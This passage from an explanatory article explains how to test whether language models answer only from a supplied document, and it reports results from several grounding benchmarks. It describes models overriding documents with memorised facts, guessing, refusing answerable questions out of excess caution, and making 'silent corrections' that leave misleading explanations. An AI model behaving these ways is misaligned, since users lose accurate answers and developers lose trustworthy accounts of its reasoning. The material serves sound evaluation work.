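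The model should show the note to anyone who will act on the answer without another check. For example, the manufacturer may be about to send invoices based on the wrong date, or a patient may be about to take the dose in an old leaflet. An accurate account of the document could still mislead them, because they would reasonably assume that the model had noticed nothing wrong.

### Four versions of the same question

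A model's own account of what it used doesn't prove that it complied, so the developer also needs a test. The test needs more than accurate documents. If a contract dates the UK's withdrawal from the EU to 31 January 2020 and the model gives that date, the developer can't tell whether the model read it or remembered it.

The developer should first ask the model each question in several wordings, without a document or any restriction, and keep the questions it answers consistently. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a method of storing documents in a model's parameters, chooses some of its facts in much the same way. For each question, the developer then takes a document containing the fact and makes two more versions, one with the fact changed and one with it removed. The model gets each version in a new session, with the same question and instructions to use only the document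 and to reply "not stated" if the answer isn't there.

The table shows how to interpret the answers if the altered contract gives 2021 as the year of withdrawal.

| Behaviour | No document, no restriction | True document | Altered document | Document without the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | Not stated |
| Override | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Filling gaps from memory | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2020 |
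| Guessing | Various years | 2020 | 2021 | Various years |
| Excessive caution | 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

With the true document, four of the five behaviours produce the same answer. Testing only the altered document would also miss a model that fills gaps from memory. To detect guessing, the developer should include some questions that the model can't answer from memory, such as questions about an invented company. If the document lacks a figure and the model gives one anyway, it must be a guess.

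The altered document has to be consistent. If the year changes in one clause but not in another, a careful model has good reason to treat the document as unreliable. *MemoReason* sets rules to prevent this, such as requiring the numbers of injured and dead to add up to the stated casualties. An AI agent drafted the questions and answers, and people corrected almost half of them. The whole process took about two hours per document.

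*Encode Once, Answer Many* refines this test by making two altered copies of the document with different invented values. If the answer changes with the copy, the model must be getting it from the document.

The developer should also record which wrong answer the model gave. In *MemoReason*, all nine models did worse on reasoning questions when fictitious names and figures replaced the real ones, with drops of up to 15.7 percentage points on some kinds of question. But the models rarely answered with the real fact, so most of these errors were not overrides. A developer who counted every wrong answer as an override would try to fix the wrong problem.

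All the versions should come from the same document. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions that required combining several facts, and to reply "I don't know" to simpler questions whose passages lacked the answer. The model learned to recognise the type of question, and then refused 62% of the simpler questions even when the passage contained the answer. A test whose versions came from different documents would let a model pass by the same kind of shortcut.

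### How many questions the test needs

Suppose a model complies on 380 of 400 altered documents, or 95%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.011.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.021, so the true rate is probably between 93% and 97%. A test with 400 questions therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that complies 95% of the time from one that complies 96%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 questions.

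Asking 20 questions about each of 20 documents gives a less precise estimate than asking one question about each of 400 documents, because one confusing document can cause several failures. *MemoReason* allows for this by resampling whole documents when it calculates its margins of error. The developer should also calculate a separate rate for each version, because an average can hide complete failure on one of them. A model that follows every document but never admits that an answer is missing would score 100% on the true and altered versions and 0% on the version that lacks the answer, for an average of 67%.

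### What current benchmarks measure

Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether models keep to a document. Each of its 1,719 examples combines a document, a request for a long answer and an instruction to use only that document (Google DeepMind, 2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same examples but uses newer models as judges. An answer fails if any claim lacks support in the document. It also fails if it avoids the question, for example by explaining a fall in revenue with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

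In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the Grounding test, one of four in Google's FACTS suite, with 74.2% (±2.0 points). GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead in the full suite with an average of 67.7%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

These margins don't include mistakes by the judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 answers, 68 of which the raters considered unsupported. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly failed 42 of the other 252, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the raters more often than either judge did, but would have caught none of the unsupported answers. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

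FACTS Grounding also uses unaltered documents from the web. It can catch a model that adds outside facts, but when the document supports a claim, the test can't show whether the model took the claim from the document or from memory.

FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, comes closer to the paired test. Its 4,992 questions come with documents that lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge (*aiXamine*, 2025). *Thomson* (2026), which uses two of these three kinds to test models for legal work, gives the example of a document with 2009 figures for people driving alone but only 2015 figures for carpooling. A model asked which group was larger in 2009 should answer "unknown". According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original results showed that models often reverted to common knowledge when the document contradicted it, and that newer models were not necessarily better.

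Some FaithEval questions are easy to answer from memory. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave a small model 1,386 FaithEval questions without any documents, and the model got 175 right. A larger model would probably get more right, which is why it matters to also test the model without documents.

Zhang and colleagues built PFaithBench, the closest thing to a full paired test. It pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that doesn't, and some of the passages are altered. They told 39 open models to answer only from the passage, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without written reasoning. The table gives percentages for six of them on the 791 questions that have both true and altered passages.

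| Model | Correct, true passage | Correct, altered passage | "I don't know" when the true passage lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 89.6 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 88.4 | 47.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 87.1 | 52.3 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 84.3 |
| Phi-4 | 83.2 | 27.3 | 75.2 |

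The six models score almost equally well on true passages. On altered passages they score from 27% to 54.2%, and the top score was the best of any model in the study. Some failures were refusals, and the published scores don't separate remembered answers from other mistakes. But the results are far worse than the perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found with one-sentence documents, so a developer should test with documents like the ones its users will supply.

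Most of the 39 models answered too readily when the passage lacked the answer. Written reasoning made this more common in 10 of the 12 models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. Larger models within a family also tended to give the true answer from memory more often, which would please a user who wanted the fact but breaks the instruction to use only the passage.

Requiring a model to handle both passages correctly is stricter than averaging its scores on them. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning did best overall, getting 78% right when the passage contained the answer and 83% when it didn't, but it handled both passages correctly for only 64% of the questions.

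*TriBench-Ko* (May 2026) tests models on the kind of work assistants do for Korean judges. Its 1,414 items are true-or-false questions about whether a prepared statement, such as a summary of a decision, is acceptable. Three lawyers checked the answers. Each false statement contains one kind of fault, such as an invented citation, an omission or "adjudicative overreach".

Overreach here means taking over the judge's role, for instance by announcing that the court finds the facts established. It doesn't cover the use of outside facts, so a model could score perfectly and still decide cases from memory. In one example, GPT-4o accepted a summary arguing that it would have been fairer to treat a mortgage contract as voidable than as void, although the court had already decided that question.

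GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of 13 models, at 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false statements. It scored 0.877 for overreach, slightly behind the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B at 0.882, but with only 175 judgments per model, this difference isn't meaningful. Omissions were much harder, with an average score of 0.450 across all the models. Qwen3.5-9B accepted one summary that had the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Every sentence in such a summary can have a source, so checking its citations would not reveal the omission.

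### Citations and stated reasoning as evidence

A correct citation shows that the source supports the claim, but not that the model got the claim from the source. A model can draw on its training to state that Paris is the capital of France, then cite a document that supports it. This hardly matters to someone checking a single answer, as long as the citation is accurate. It matters to a developer who wants to know what the model will do when the document changes, and giving the model an altered version of the document tests that better than checking its citations.

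The developer could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four open models answer this question. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the researchers edited these results after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Replacing the document never changed what the model reported, even though the model could quote the new document. When the researchers copied in the results for the same question and answer from a run with a different document, every report matched that other run.

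So the models relied on traces from when they produced the answer, which are more informative than a guess made afterwards. But Afendulev and colleagues could not determine whether the traces record that the model used the document or only that a suitable one was available. They also kept only cases where the original report was the expected one, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right.

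Stated reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. *RFEval* (2026) gives models a flawed line of reasoning and checks whether their final answers follow from what they write next. A model passes if it points out the flaw and corrects it, but fails if it makes a "silent correction", reaching the right answer without acknowledging the flaw. The user then gets a correct answer with a misleading explanation. A model that changes a date in a contract without comment misleads its reader in a similar way, but in that case the reader may not want the correction at all.

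The same weakness affects a model's list of beliefs it didn't use, but the paired test can measure how complete that list is. If the model knows that the UK left the EU in 2020, the list should mention this when the contract gives 2021 and contain nothing about the date when the contract gives 2020. If the model lists the real date for 300 of 400 altered contracts, it fails to report one conflict in four, so an empty list is not good evidence that a contract is correct.
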